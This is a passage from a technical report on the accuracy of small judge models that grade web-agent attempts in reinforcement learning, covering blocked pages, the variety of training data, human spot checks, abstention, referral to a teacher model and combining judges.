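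Blocked pages are common on live websites. Yang and colleagues examined 100 failed attempts on Online-Mind2Web, made without the paid browser service that helps agents get past blocks. They attributed 51 of the failures to access or environment problems, such as CAPTCHAs and pages that didn't load. In most of these cases, the agent had been following a reasonable plan. A judge should still fail an attempt if a block kept the agent from finishing, but it shouldn't fail it for a block the agent got past. Sun and colleagues found that judges sometimes get this wrong, though such cases made up only 0.6% of the judges' errors. There is no direct evidence that small judges do worse on blocked pages, but they may have been trained on fewer of them, since researchers often remove blocked attempts from the training data.

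### What might help

There is little evidence that training on more varied sites makes a judge more accurate on sites it has not seen. OpenWebRL-Judge-8B was trained on far more web attempts than SeekJudge-9B or the World State Model, but SeekJudge-9B has a higher F1 on AgentRewardBench, and the World State Model is only a point behind OpenWebRL-Judge-8B. The three also differ in their starting models, inputs and teachers, so this comparison can't show whether variety helps. Any benefit from variety may also not show up on AgentRewardBench, because most of it uses a few self-hosted sites.

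A large collection can still lack variety. For OS-Shepherd's web data, Sun and colleagues sampled about 32,000 instructions, and the 20 most common types of task made up about 65% of them. Many of these were simple lookups, such as prices and opening hours. A student model could train on thousands of attempts at such lookups and still learn little about judging an unfamiliar checkout process.

Human spot checks give the most direct evidence, especially if they focus on new sites. If 30% of the attempts that a student passes on a site are failures, checking ten passes gives a 97% chance of finding at least one of these failures. If the share is 10%, the chance is 65%. In a study by Sun and colleagues, three independent annotators reached the same verdict on only 75% of trajectories, so it is worth having a second person check any surprising result.

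Another option is to let the student abstain on some attempts and to leave those out of the update. This works only if the student is uncertain when it is wrong. It may well be uncertain about a confusing page, but it could confidently misjudge the review page that looks like a confirmation. Disagreement between several judges isn't a reliable warning sign either, because they tend to fail on the same trajectories. An agent also can't learn from a site if the student declines to grade most attempts there.

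Referring uncertain cases to the teacher would keep those attempts in training. Results on OSReward, Sun and colleagues' benchmark, give a rough idea of the benefit. Replacing all of OS-Shepherd-9B's verdicts with those of Claude Opus 4.8 would raise accuracy from 86.1% to 89.7%, and from 60.2% to 69.7% on the hard set. Most of the benefit would come from difficult attempts, if the student could identify them. At the prices in that study, referring 15% of the 43,200 verdicts in a typical OpenWebRL run would cost about $640, compared with about $4,200 for all of them.

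Combining judges could in principle work much better than using any single judge. For 99% of the trajectories in OSReward, at least one judge in the pool gave the right verdict. But a majority vote achieves little of that possible improvement, because it doesn't identify which judge is right. Giving a judge more time to reason helped weak models by a few points and strong ones hardly at all. Sun and colleagues suggest that instructing judges to verify completion explicitly might help more, but they haven't tested it.

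A developer can test the student on a new website without relying on its confidence. The training software already records each page's address, so it can send the first 50 attempts on any unfamiliar site to both the student and the teacher. At Opus 4.8's price of about 10 cents a verdict, that would cost $5 per site. If the two models' verdicts mostly match, and a person who checks a few of the attempts agrees with them, the developer can then use the student alone. The same check is worth repeating when the pass rate on a known site suddenly changes, since the site may have been redesigned.
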